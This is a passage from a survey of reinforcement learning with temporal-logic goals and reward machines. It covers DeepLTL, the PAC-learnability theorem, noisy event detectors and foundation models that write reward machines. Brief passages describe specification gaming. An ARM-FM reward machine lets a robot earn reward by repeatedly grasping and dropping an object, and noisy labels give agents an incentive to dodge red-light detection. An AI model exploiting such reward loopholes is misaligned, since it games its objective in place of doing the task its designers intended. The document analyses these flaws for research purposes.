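DeepLTL builds the automaton only after training, when a user supplies a formula. During training, the agent practises on random "reach-avoid sequences", in which each stage has one set of labels to reach and another to avoid. The coffee task would be "reach coffee while avoiding decorations, then reach the office while avoiding decorations". The agent earns 1 for completing the sequence and −1 for meeting a forbidden label.

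Once the user supplies a formula, DeepLTL translates it into an automaton, searches for paths to a loop through an accepting state, and turns each path into a reach-avoid sequence. Its network then estimates how well the agent could follow each sequence from its current position, and the agent follows the most promising one until the automaton changes state. Because the agent has learned to follow sequences in general, a larger automaton requires no additional training. DeepLTL can also handle endless tasks, such as visiting blue and green in turn.

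Jackermeier and Abate compared the two systems on 16 formulas that neither had seen in training. In ZoneEnv, a simulated robot drives among eight coloured circles, and in FlatWorld, a point moves among coloured regions that can overlap. The table shows the range of average success rates across the formulas in each environment.

| Environment | Formulas | LTL2Action | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld | 5 | 41–79% | 97–100% |
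| ZoneEnv | 6 | 14–93% | 90–98% |
| FlatWorld | 5 | 7–100% | 86–100% |

LTL2Action did worse here than in its own tests partly because most of these formulas differ in form from the ones it trained on. When Jackermeier and Abate trained it on more complicated formulas, its performance fell. DeepLTL did better on unfamiliar tasks. It had trained on LetterWorld sequences of at most three stages, yet it completed 98% of tasks with 12 letters in a row and 95% of tasks with six stages that each had a letter to avoid. LTL2Action completed 89% and 13%, respectively.

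The automata in these experiments were mostly small. Those for the six ZoneEnv formulas had four to eight states. Success rates on two larger ones, with 15 and 19 states, were 92% and 94%, in line with the rest.

Jackermeier and Abate also tested DeepLTL on a LetterWorld formula with 11 different letters and an automaton of 656 states. DeepLTL satisfied it in 98% of runs, but succeeded in only 82% on a much simpler task, in which the agent had to reach f while avoiding a, b, c, d and e, and then reach g. That task needs only four automaton states, but ten of the 49 squares are off limits until the agent reaches f. Jackermeier and Abate conclude that a formula's difficulty depends mainly on how the environment behaves. One large formula is limited evidence, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that agents fail because automata are big.

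The method cannot be run on a formula whose automaton is too large to build. The search could become a problem even with smaller automata, because the published version explores every path. Ten errands that can be done in any order need only 1,024 states, but there are 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders.

### Successors

Two later papers address the growth of the alphabet. DeepLTL represents each stage as a list of labels, and these lists get long when many events can happen at once. Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate (2025) replace the lists with Boolean formulas in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* and test the idea in an environment based on chess.

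*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) computes the shortest suitable formula with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard tool for simplifying digital circuits. With events a, b, c and d, for example, the four labels {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d} reduce to a ∧ ¬c. The network can then use what it has learned about a and c separately. The software still has to build the automaton, and it needs the set of possible labels in advance.

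LOTUS, the 2026 system that Zhang and colleagues tried on a physical robot arm, follows LTL2Action in rewriting the formula after each step and processing the result as a graph. In LTL2Action, the network that processes formulas learns only through the errors of the network that chooses actions. LOTUS also trains it directly on the reward. Zhang and colleagues report a gain of more than 25% over earlier methods when tasks have more sub-goals or more parallel parts than those in training.

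### Shorter ways to describe a task

De Giacomo and colleagues made the task description more compact by splitting it into a reward machine and a "clock", a second machine that decides which steps count. If a rule concerns only every other step, the clock tracks odd and even steps so the reward machine doesn't have to. Software can merge the two in polynomial time into a machine with at most as many states as the product of their sizes. De Giacomo and colleagues also give a construction that folds the clock back into a single LTLf formula, but that formula could grow doubly exponentially.

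*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to the reward machine. In the paper's example, the agent must observe the letter A some number of times, then B once, and then C exactly as many times as A. No ordinary reward machine can express this for an unlimited number of As, but a counting automaton needs only two working states and one counter. But the agent still has to learn what to do at each count. If an episode lasts 100 steps and the counter can rise by one per step, the two states can produce about 200 combinations of state and count.

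Olivieri and colleagues instead use first-order formulas to shrink the vocabulary. One arithmetic condition can replace several hand-coded propositions, but software still translates the formula into an automaton and combines it with the environment. All three approaches make tasks easier to write, but the agent still has to learn the same distinctions.

Brindise and colleagues propose tracking each part of a formula separately as true, false or open. For "collect key A and key B", the software keeps a record for each key, for each "eventually" and for the whole task. The number of records grows with the length of the formula, so the software doesn't have to construct an exponentially large set of states. Their paper is mainly theoretical and does not test whether agents learn better this way.

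### Whether size was the binding limit

Automaton size was probably not the main limit in published work. Most of the tested formulas are small enough for standard tools to translate into automata almost instantly. When researchers tried much longer tasks, agents often succeeded, and some of the worst results came from short formulas in difficult environments.

The small formulas could be a symptom of state explosion, because researchers may avoid tasks they expect their tools to fail on. Brindise and colleagues lean towards this explanation, although they also blame the amount of sampling that guarantees require. But in 2021 LTL2Action made it possible to train agents without building automata, and much of the later work still uses letter grids and coloured zones. When Zhang and colleagues moved to robot arms, the clean-up and toilet tasks needed only two or three sub-goals.

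State explosion still limits methods that need a table of values, a record for every machine state or a complete automaton, especially when a task has many unordered parts. The neural agents in this section seem to be limited more by their vocabulary of propositions. Jackermeier and Abate varied the number of coloured regions in FlatWorld from eight to 20, with one proposition for each. Performance generally fell as they added propositions, and results varied more between training runs, because some agents never learned to reach one of the regions and so failed every task that included it. These agents can handle a longer formula without further training, but a new event requires a working detector and, in the main experiments, a newly trained policy.

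## The 2021 proof on which temporal-logic goals can be learned with guarantees

Even an agent that can handle very long formulas may not be guaranteed to have learned its task. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved that no learning algorithm can guarantee this for a large class of LTL formulas. Their result is the main evidence for the second explanation, that some temporal goals are impossible to learn with guarantees.

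### What a PAC guarantee promises

A learning agent has to estimate from samples how likely each action is to lead to each state, and the samples may be unrepresentative. "Probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning therefore allows for an error ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible. For an LTL formula, a policy's value is the probability that a run satisfies the formula. If the best policy succeeds in 98% of runs, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, then training must have at least a 90% chance of producing a policy that succeeds in at least 93% of runs.

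The algorithm must do this within N samples, a number the user can calculate beforehand. N may depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know. It must therefore be large enough for every environment of that size. Algorithms with this guarantee have long existed for ordinary discounted reward, as Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues recount in their 2025 overview, *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*.

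### The theorem

Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if there is some number H such that the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. The formula coffee ∧ X coffee ("coffee now and at the next step") is finitary, with H = 2. F office is not, because a run that hasn't reached the office after a million steps may still reach it. G ¬decoration is not finitary either, because a run that has broken nothing so far may still break something. The coffee task from the first section, read as LTL over endless runs, has both problems.

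Alur and colleagues published a similar theorem at about the same time. According to Yang and colleagues, that theorem shows only that some "always" formula is unlearnable, while their own covers every formula and so establishes exactly which ones are learnable.

### Two environments and one rare transition

The proof starts with the simple goal F h, "eventually reach h". The agent begins in state g and has two actions. In the first environment, action a₁ leads to h with probability p, and action a₂ leads to a dead end q with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays in g. The second environment is the same except that the two actions are swapped.

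An agent that always picks the right action is certain to reach h, however small p is, because it can keep trying forever. But the right action in one environment is the wrong one in the other. Any policy's chances of success in the two environments add up to 1, so no policy can be close to perfect in both.

Until the agent leaves g, its samples look the same in both environments, so it can only guess which one it is in. The probability that it stays in g for all N tries is (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million and N is 100,000, this is about 90.5%. However the agent guesses, it will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two environments, so the algorithm fails in that environment with a probability of at least 45%.

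Turning the calculation round gives the number of samples that any algorithm needs:

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

| Probability p of leaving g | Chance that 100,000 tries miss the transition | Minimum N for δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | practically 0 | 1,600 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 37% | 161,000 |
| 1 in a million | 90% | 1.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | 99.99% | 1.6 billion |

For any N the user fixes in advance, a small enough p makes that N insufficient. A better exploration strategy does not help, because the proof holds even when the algorithm can sample any action in any state, which a real agent usually can't do.

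The underlying problem is that a tiny change in the environment can move the probability of achieving an "eventually" goal from 0 to 1. If an action has no chance of opening a door, the agent never gets through, but if the chance is one in a billion per try, the agent is certain to get through given unlimited time. No finite sample can reliably tell the two cases apart. Jothimurugan and colleagues call this sensitivity a lack of robustness and credit the observation to a 2017 paper by Littman and others.

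### Extending the proof to other formulas

To cover every non-finitary formula, Yang and colleagues look for a run whose outcome is never settled after finitely many steps. One kind is an endless run that satisfies the formula by repeating some pattern of events. They call it "uncommittable" if, after any number of repetitions, some continuation would still violate the formula. For example, a run that avoids decorations forever is uncommittable under G ¬decoration, because the agent could break one at any moment. The opposite kind is a run that violates the formula even though some continuation could always have satisfied it, such as a run that never reaches the office when the task is to get there.

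Every non-finitary formula has an uncommittable run of one of the two kinds. This run appears in the formula's automaton as a loop that satisfies the formula and has a path to a loop that violates it, or the reverse. The proof replaces g, h and q with chains of states labeled with the events of these loops. In the resulting environments, satisfying the formula is equivalent to reaching h, so the same bound on N applies.

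For the other half of the theorem, they turn a finitary formula into a reward machine and apply an existing PAC algorithm for tasks of fixed length. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the number of samples that suffices is

|S||A|H³/ε² + |S|²|A|H⁴/ε,

where |S| counts the states of the product and |A| the actions. For 400 product states, four actions, 100 steps and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 6 × 10¹⁴ samples. A simulator running a million steps per second would need 20 years. The formula is an upper limit, and learning may take far less, but "learnable with a guarantee" is plainly a long way from "learnable in practice".

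### What the experiments measured

Yang and colleagues also checked whether existing algorithms behave as the theorem predicts. They combined five published ways of turning LTL into reward with three standard learners (Q-learning, double Q-learning and SARSA) to make 15 algorithms. They tested these in the two-action environment above, varying p from 0.001 to 0.1 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000. They also used a gridworld with the task F goal, in which some cells trap the agent permanently and each move from an ordinary cell fails with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. For each setting, they repeated the training many times and estimated how often it produced a policy within 0.1 of the optimum.

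In the two-action environment, a typical algorithm's success rate rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as the number of samples increased. The curve shifted to the right as p fell, so more samples were needed to reach the same success rate. The other algorithms and the gridworld gave similar results. The researchers describe the growth in samples as exponential, but their lower bound grows only in proportion to 1/p, so a transition ten times rarer takes ten times as many tries.

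These experiments confirm that the required number of samples depends on a probability that users do not normally know. They also show that the algorithms succeed once they have enough samples. Two small environments cannot show how often real tasks depend on a very rare transition.

### Deadlines and prior knowledge

Under the theorem, the simplest way to get a guarantee is to add a deadline. "Reach the office within 1,000 steps" is finitary. Deadlines take long formulas in plain LTL ("a holds for 100 steps" takes a conjunction of 100 terms), but researchers have designed languages with compact notation for them. Jothimurugan and colleagues say that finite-horizon specifications are often sufficient in practice. In the two-action environment with p at one in a million, the best policy meets a 1,000-step deadline only 0.1% of the time, so guessing wrong lowers the agent's chance of success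 by at most 0.1 percentage points. The deadline restores the guarantee because the goal no longer includes success that takes a million steps.

Knowing something about the environment can also make a guarantee possible. Suppose an engineer can promise that every possible transition has a probability of at least one in 1,000. Trying an action about 6,900 times will then reveal any given outcome with 99.9% probability. Jothimurugan and colleagues list other kinds of knowledge that work, including which transitions are possible, how fast the environment settles into its long-run behaviour, and limits on how long runs last. Someone who programmed a gridworld can look these facts up, but for a robot in a building, establishing them may be as hard as learning the policy.

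An algorithm can also report whatever accuracy it has reached when time runs out. Yang and colleagues cite a 2019 method by Ashok and others that returns a policy together with the ε it achieved. In the worst case ε is 1, a bound that every policy meets.

### Discounting the future

The theorem concerns LTL and does not cover reward machines with a discount factor. A follow-up paper, *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023), gives a general condition sufficient for a guarantee. For any tolerance ε, there must be a number of steps H such that any two runs that agree on their first H steps get scores within ε of each other.

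Discounted reward machines meet this condition. If no single reward exceeds 1, the rewards after step H add at most γ^H/(1 − γ) to the discounted total. With γ = 0.9, this bound falls below 0.01 after 66 steps, so the algorithm can ignore the rest of the run. Yang and colleagues proved that geometric LTL, in which each temporal operator expires after a random time, also meets the condition. "Eventually reach the goal" then means reaching it within a random time limit, which might average ten steps.

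However, discounting can change which policy is best. Jothimurugan and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first reaches the goal immediately half the time and otherwise traps the agent forever. The second leads to a waiting state, from which the agent has a small chance of moving to the goal at each step. If the task is "eventually reach the goal", the second action is better because it succeeds with certainty. But if the agent earns 1 for every step it spends at the goal, with γ = 0.9 and a 1% chance per step of leaving the waiting state, the first action is worth 4.5 and the second only 0.74, so a reward-maximising agent chooses the first.

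A discount factor closer to 1 would reverse the preference, but a slower waiting state would restore it. Several methods translate LTL into discounted rewards that have the right optimum if the discount factor is high enough, but how high depends on the unknown transition probabilities. A user picking a value therefore faces the original difficulty again. Shao considers the existing LTL methods with optimality guarantees impractical for this reason and because they need too many samples.

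### Averaging over the long run

Averaging the reward per step over an endless run removes the penalty for delay. An agent that reaches its goal after a million steps and then earns a reward of 1 at every step still has a long-run average of 1. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) uses average reward to translate any LTL formula into rewards without changing which policies are best.

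The translation needs a reward machine. The paper's example is a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. With an ordinary reward function, a car that visits once and a car that never visits have the same long-run average reward, because a single visit doesn't affect an average over infinitely many steps. A machine with three states (no visit, one visit, more than one) can give a reward of 1 per step while the count is one.

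In an unknown environment, the machine must also record which transitions the agent has seen, because those transitions determine which loops could satisfy the formula forever. With 100 possible transitions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ sets to distinguish, so the general construction is exponentially large.

The accompanying algorithm solves a series of discounted problems. In round k it uses a discount factor of 1 − 1/k and allows an error of 1/k and a failure probability of 1/k². These failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail, and from some round onwards every policy the algorithm returns is optimal. This settled an open question by showing that agents can learn LTL goals in the limit. It does not contradict the 2021 theorem, because there is no way to tell whether the algorithm has reached that round.

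### Whether missing guarantees held the languages back

The theorem probably explains little of the low uptake. Discounted reward machines are the best comparison, since they have the guarantee that LTL lacks but have stayed in the same small domains. If the missing guarantee had been holding users back, reward machines should have spread further.

Most of the tasks that researchers train on also fall outside the theorem, or would if they were given a time limit. HalfCheetah had 1,000 steps to run its laps, and a delivery robot is limited by its battery and its working day. A goal that really is open-ended would remain hard to learn in any other notation. Long-run average reward, for example, uses no logic and is not PAC-learnable either.

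Deep reinforcement learning spread without such guarantees. The PAC results above, both positive and negative, assume a finite set of states, so they have little bearing on neural networks that read camera images. LTL2Action and DeepLTL have no PAC guarantee but complete most of their test tasks. DIRL, a method from Alur's group, splits a specification into sub-tasks and plans a route through them. Jothimurugan and colleagues acknowledge that it does not guarantee an optimal policy, but recommend it because it handles complex specifications and learned robotic pick-and-place tasks from fewer than 400,000 samples.

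The argument from deep learning is weaker for people who choose temporal logic because they need assurance. Yang and colleagues name traffic control, robotics and autonomous vehicles as fields where the missing guarantee matters. Occasional failures that would be a nuisance in a game-playing agent are dangerous in a car, and an engineer may see little point in writing an exact requirement if training isn't guaranteed to meet it. Adding a deadline would put many of these requirements back in the class that the theorem shows is learnable, but the engineer would then face sample bounds like the 20-year one above. The engineer would also need a labelling function that reports each event correctly, which every result in this section assumes.

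## Hand-built event detectors and what happens when they err

The guarantees in the last section and nearly all the experiments described before it assume that every label is correct. Someone has to write the code that produces those labels. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) argues that this need for hand-written code prevents people from using reward machines with most existing environments.

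An environment is usually defined to return only the new state and a reward after each action, so a user has to modify its code to add a labelling function. The main difficulty is computing the events. Returning them is easier, since environments in Gymnasium, the most widely used library, also return a dictionary of extra information where a programmer could put them.

Krug and Neider also point out that a labelling function must be general enough to serve many tasks in the same environment, yet specific enough to include the exact events used in each one. On the office grid, for example, a user who wants to reward the agent for stopping at an unmarked square needs a new proposition. Without it, no simple reward machine (the kind that outputs numbers) can express the task, although an ordinary reward function could do so in one line. The programmer can keep extending the labelling function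 or try to foresee every task at the start, but they consider both impractical.

### Guards that read the raw state

Their remedy is the symbolic reward machine, which has no labelling function. Each arrow in the diagram carries a guard, a formula over the numbers in the environment's state, and the machine follows the arrow whose guard is true. If the coffee is in column 3, row 6 and the office in column 4, row 4, the coffee task without decorations looks like this:

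| Machine state | Guard | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | x = 3 and y = 6 | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | any other position | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (has coffee) | x = 4 and y = 4 | end | 1 |
| u₁ | any other position | u₁ | 0 |

The guards are linear equations and inequalities, combined with "and", "or" and "not". For every possible input, exactly one next state must be available.

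Krug and Neider's algorithm QSRM replaces the labels in the 2018 method QRM with guards. They tested it on an office grid of 15 × 11 squares and on a continuous version of the same office. In one task, the robot had to visit the left inner office, then the right one, and then return to its starting point, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. On the grid, QSRM and QRM both reached the best possible score, while Q-learning without a machine did badly. In the continuous office, a deep Q-network also did badly, although it received the last 100 states, which should have covered the task.

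With the same random seeds, QSRM and QRM gave identical results. Krug and Neider expected this, because a guard does the same job as a line of the labelling function. With symbolic reward machines, the user no longer has to modify the environment but must still know and specify where the coffee is. That information is also harder to reuse, because if someone moves the coffee machine, the user must correct the symbolic reward machine for every task that mentions coffee instead of one labelling function.

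Another algorithm, LSRM, removes more of the handwork by learning the machine during training. It starts with a one-state machine and compares its predicted rewards with the actual ones. When they differ, LSRM stores the run as a counterexample, and a constraint solver searches for the smallest machine that fits every stored run. In the most automatic version, the user supplies only a template, such as "x lies between b₁ and b₂, and y between b₃ and b₄", and the solver finds the bounds.

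On the grid, LSRM's policies reached the best possible score, and the machines it learned gave the right reward on every possible run. In the continuous office, its policies were good but not optimal, and the edges it found for the first room were off by at most about 0.002 units. LSRM also did well, though again not optimally, on a modified Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car must rock its way out of a valley. In the modified version, the car had to climb the right-hand hill, return to the valley and nearly stop, and then climb the left-hand hill.

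However, LSRM can only learn from an environment that already scores the whole sequence correctly. In these experiments, a symbolic reward machine inside the environment computed the rewards. LSRM can therefore recover a task that someone has already programmed, but it does not help anyone specify a new one.

The states in these tests also consist of two numbers with plain meanings, either two coordinates or a position and a velocity. Krug and Neider do not discuss images, but their template looks unsuitable for them. A greyscale image of 84 × 84 pixels has 7,056 components, so a single guard would need 14,112 bounds, two per pixel, and could still only require each pixel's brightness to fall within a fixed range. When a coffee cup moves a few pixels or sits in shadow, the brightness of many pixels changes even though the object is the same. Guards on raw numbers work where a simulator has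 already turned the scene into coordinates. Elsewhere, a detector must still recognise the cup, and it will sometimes be wrong.

### One false event in 500 steps

Suppose a detector wrongly reports an event on 1% of steps. If its errors are independent, the probability of at least one false report in 500 steps is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. With an error rate of 0.1%, the probability is still 39%. The office grid has eight propositions, and the chance of a false report rises with each one that needs a detector.

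| False reports per step | One detector, 500 steps | Eight detectors, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | practically 100% |
| 0.1% | 39% | 98% |
| 0.01% | 5% | 33% |
| 0.001% | 0.5% | 4% |

To keep the risk below 1% in a 500-step run, a single detector may raise only about one false alarm in 50,000 steps.

One false detection can spoil the whole run. If the coffee detector misfires at step 40, while the robot is in an empty corridor, the reward machine moves from u₀ to u₁, and no transition leads back. For the remaining 460 steps, it will give a reward of 1 for entering the office without coffee, and a policy that relies on the machine state will head straight there. A false detection of a decoration ends the task immediately. With an ordinary Markovian reward, a false detection corrupts the reward for only one step, but a reward machine carries the error forward because its state records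 past events.

How much harm a detector error does depends on the task diagram. In a patrol that cycles through A, B, C and D, a false "B" makes the robot skip one visit, after which the machine tracks the robot correctly again. A missed event also does less harm if the robot can repeat it, for instance by stepping on the coffee square again. Errors in real detectors are rarely independent. A shadow that looks like a decoration will probably look like one whenever the robot passes. Such clustering leaves more runs free of errors, but a learning agent can exploit a mistake that recurs reliably.

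### Beliefs about the machine state

Most events are rare, so even a good detector's alarms are less reliable than its accuracy suggests. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) give the example of an office grid of 108 squares, two of which have coffee. The sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not coffee is present. If the agent is equally likely to be on any square, then in 10,800 steps it stands on a coffee square 200 times on average, and the sensor fires on 198 of them. It also fires on 106 of the other 10,600 steps. Only 198 of the 304 alarms are real, so when the sensor fires, there is just a 65% chance that the agent has found coffee.

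The simplest response is thresholding, which treats an event as true if its probability exceeds some cut-off, such as 50%, and then runs the machine as usual. This throws away the doubt. An agent can instead keep a probability b(u) for every machine state u and update it after each step:

b′(u′) = Σ b(u) P(L).

The sum runs over every pair of old state u and label L that would move the machine to u′, and P(L) is the probability that L is the correct label. After the first coffee alarm, the agent assigns 65% probability to u₁ and 35% to u₀. The policy takes these probabilities and the agent's position as input, so it can learn to visit a second coffee square before going to the office.

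The update treats every step as new evidence, which is often wrong. If the agent stays on the same square and the sensor keeps firing, its belief in u₁ rises from 65% to 88% and then to 96%, although it has learned nothing new about the square. Steps where the sensor doesn't fire have a similar effect. After one such step, the chance that the sensor has missed a coffee square is about 0.02%. Over 500 such steps, these chances add up to a belief of about 9% that the agent has coffee.

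### Agents that exploit the error

*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) showed that thresholding and belief updating can both fail badly. In its mining grid, a robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot. The robot receives a reward of 1 for delivering gold and loses 0.05 for each move, and reaching the depot without gold ends the run. It can't tell whether it has dug up gold, and has only an estimated probability that each square contains some. Thresholding worked while the errors in these estimates were small, but failed as soon as an error put any square on the wrong side of the cut-off. Belief updating performed poorly overall. Its agents usually dug in the same square repeatedly, which raised their belief that they had gold without producing any.

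A version that treated repeated digs as giving the same result was much more robust. But Li and colleagues note that it is hard to apply beyond small problems whose states can be listed in a table, because someone has to specify how each event depends on earlier ones.

They then used two tasks in which the agent receives images showing only part of its surroundings. In the traffic-light task, a car must cross an intersection to collect a package and cross again to get home, without running a red light. The car sees only what is in front of it, so it can't see the light while reversing through the intersection. If the light is green more often than red, thresholding always counts it as green in this case. This gives the agent an incentive to reverse through the intersection, and agents trained with thresholding made no progress on the actual task.

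In the kitchen task, a robot must make sure that the dishes are clean, the table is clear and the bin is empty. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already, but the robot can't check from outside the kitchen. Belief updating treats every step as a new one-in-three chance that the dishes are done. After t steps in the hallway, it gives a probability of 1 − (2/3)ᵗ, which is 98% after ten steps, although the correct figure is still 33%. Agents trained with belief updating failed to learn the task.

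Li and colleagues' own method trains a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, to predict the machine state from everything the agent has seen and done. The network can learn that the dishes do not get washed while the agent waits in the hallway. Averaged over eight runs, the method did about as well in both tasks as an agent given the true machine state. A recurrent policy without the machine performed poorly.

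Despite this success, Parac and colleagues report that both this approach and a 2024 successor by Li and colleagues, *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, need perfect labels during training. That is feasible if the agent trains in a simulator and only has to cope with unreliable sensors afterward. The approach doesn't help someone who has no error-free detector.

### Learning a machine from noisy runs

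*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced Prob-IRM, a method designed for that situation, which learns the reward machine as well as the policy. Each recorded run has a probability attached to every event, and Prob-IRM uses these probabilities to sample several versions of the run in which each event either happened or didn't. A logic-learning program then searches for a short set of rules that explains most of these versions, with a penalty for each one left unexplained. The penalty is larger for versions that were sampled more often, so the program tends to treat rare ones as sensor errors. If the resulting reward machine often mispredicts how runs end, Prob-IRM learns a new one.

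The 2024 experiments used three tasks on the office grid, with noise only in the sensors for the first event of each task. The researchers tuned these sensors so that an alarm had a 90%, 80% or 50% chance of being real. Prob-IRM usually performed as well as agents given a handwritten machine. It did worse at 50% when the agent had to fetch both coffee and mail, and at 80% and 50% when it had to visit A, B, C and D in order. When all three sensors relevant to the coffee task were noisy, training at 50% did not finish within 24 hours, and the lowest practical level was roughly 75%.

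For the 2026 paper, Parac and colleagues replaced the tables with neural networks and added water world, the box of drifting coloured balls. They compared Prob-IRM with ISA, which learns a machine as if all labels were correct, and with a recurrent network that received the noisy labels but had no machine. Again, only the sensors for the first event were noisy, with a "confidence" (in this paper, the probability that an alarm is real) of 100%, 90% or 80%.

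| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee to office | succeeds at every level | good only without noise | never succeeds consistently |
| Coffee and mail to office | succeeds at every level | good only without noise | fails |
| A, B, C, D in order | succeeds at 100% and 90%, weaker at 80% | good only without noise | fails |
| Red, green, blue | succeeds at every level | good only without noise | learns much more slowly |
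| Red before green, blue at any time | succeeds at every level | worse with noise | succeeds, but more slowly |
| Red, green, blue, cyan | succeeds at every level | fails even without noise | makes no progress |

Without noise, ISA failed on the last task because its rule search ran out of time. The other rows support the view that detector errors are a serious obstacle to methods that trust every label. They also show that a reward machine can be useful when its labels are unreliable, since the recurrent network received the same labels and did worse.

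The noise was milder than the confidence percentages suggest. On the 108-square grid, a coffee sensor reaches 80% confidence only if it is right about 99.5% of the time. A sensor that is right 95% of the time would reach 26% confidence, which is lower than any level in either paper.

Detector errors also did more harm on longer tasks. With 80% confidence, Prob-IRM learned to visit up to three locations in order, got worse at four and deteriorated sharply at five. Parac and colleagues explain that runs without errors become exponentially rarer as tasks get longer. If five real events each have a probability of 80%, a version of the run sampled from those probabilities contains all five only 33% of the time, even without false alarms. Lower confidence also slows the search for rules. On the four-location task, the search took less than 2% of training time on average at 90% confidence, but 27%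 at 80%, and 75% in the worst run. LTL2Action, which had perfect labels, completed sequences of 15 letters.

The most realistic test replaced the artificial sensors with linear classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. Their average F1 scores, which combine false alarms and missed events and equal 1 for a perfect detector, were 0.94 for coffee, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for decorations. Prob-IRM ended below the best possible performance on the coffee task. The agent with the correct handwritten machine did only slightly better and also fell short, so a correct statement of the task did not make up for the detectors' errors.

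When all three sensors in the coffee task were noisy, agents with the correct, handwritten machine did worse than those with a learned one. Small probabilities of "coffee" and "office" accumulated at every step until the agent's belief that it had finished was high enough to end the run early. This belief grew more slowly with the learned machine because of its structure.

All of these experiments keep one perfect detector, because the agent always receives a correct signal of whether a run has ended in success or failure. Parac and colleagues suggest that a human supervisor could provide this signal. Their assumption helps explain why the event vocabulary can be blamed even though any reward, formal or not, depends on detecting something. A person can judge at the end of a run whether coffee has reached the office. A reward machine also needs detectors that report at every step whether the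 robot has picked up the coffee or touched a decoration.

### Learning the symbols themselves

Reliable final outcomes can serve as evidence about the events that led to them. Parac and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Verginis and colleagues that improves its estimate of the labelling function while it learns the machine and the policy. However, the method updates its estimates when the agent revisits a state, so it does not easily extend to continuous environments, where an agent almost never returns to exactly the same state.

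Neural reward machines, which Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco proposed in 2024, go further and learn the symbols from raw data. The user supplies the machine but no labelling function. A neural network takes each observation and gives a probability for each symbol, and these probabilities determine how likely the machine is to be in each of its states. The machine then predicts the reward, and the network learns from the difference between the predicted and actual reward. In the coffee task, nobody has to mark which images show coffee. The network has to find an assignment of images to symbols under which the rewarded runs, and only those, contain "coffee" followed by "office".

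Rewards are not always enough to identify the correct assignment. If the task is to bring coffee and mail in either order, a network that mistakes each for the other still predicts every reward correctly. The mistake is harmless until someone reuses the network for a task that needs only coffee. Parac and colleagues describe a related problem for methods that learn the machine. If the only way to the office leads past the coffee, a machine that checks only for the office fits every run, so the learner leaves coffee out of the task.

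The network also needs some successful runs to learn from, and these are rare early in training if the reward comes only at the end. A detector that worked before training began would avoid this problem. Newer systems such as ARM-FM, Ground-Compose-Reinforce and RM-VLM are attempts to obtain one without hand-coding it for each task. A language-model agent that acts through tool calls already produces a log of named events.

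## Foundation models that write the task and detect the events

Foundation models, the large pretrained models behind current chatbots, can write code and describe pictures. They might therefore take over writing reward machines and building their detectors, which people have done by hand. Three recent systems divide this work in different ways.

*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses a foundation model to write the machine, a short instruction for each stage, and the code that detects the machine's events. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) mostly keeps handwritten machines and trains a neural network on a small set of labelled recordings to detect events. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) uses a language model to write the machine and a vision-language model, which takes both text and images, to detect the events.

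### Writing the machine

In ARM-FM, a model receives a picture of the environment, a description of its objects, the mission in a sentence or two and a format for the answer. It proposes a reward machine, a second model criticises the proposal, and the two repeat this for several rounds. A person may check the result. One of the tasks is DoorKey, from a set of gridworlds called MiniGrid, in which the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a green square. ARM-FM produced this machine for it:

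| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no key) | has the key | u₁ | 0.2 |
| u₁ (has key) | no longer has the key | u₀ | −0.2 |
| u₁ | a door is open | u₂ | 0.3 |
| u₂ (door open) | at the goal | u₃ | 1 |

The penalty for dropping the key cancels the reward for picking it up, so the agent can't gain reward by repeating the two. The machine for Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, lacks this protection. It gives 0.2 for coming near the object and 0.4 for grasping it, but deducts only 0.4 when the robot lets go, and then returns to its starting state. The robot can therefore earn 0.2 each time it approaches, grasps and drops the object. The critic missed this loophole, although its instructions include a check for such loopholes. The trained agents don't seem to have ended up repeating this cycle, since they solved most of the tasks more often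 than agents without the machine.

The machine printed for a Minecraft-like task has a more obvious mistake. It attaches the rewards for stone, iron and diamond to arrows that don't exist, so as printed it would reward the agent only for wood. The agent learned the whole sequence, so the code that ran was probably different.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues measured how often models make such mistakes by having several open models write machines and detection code for 1,000 gridworld tasks. Larger models were correct more often, and Mistral-Small was better at writing machines than detection code. Another language model graded the answers, so the results are better evidence of a trend than of an exact error rate.

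Parac and Ardon used a stricter test. They checked whether each generated machine accepted the same minimal sequences of labels, up to 15 steps long, as a machine written by an expert. The language model, Gemma-4-31B, made ten attempts at each of 12 tasks.

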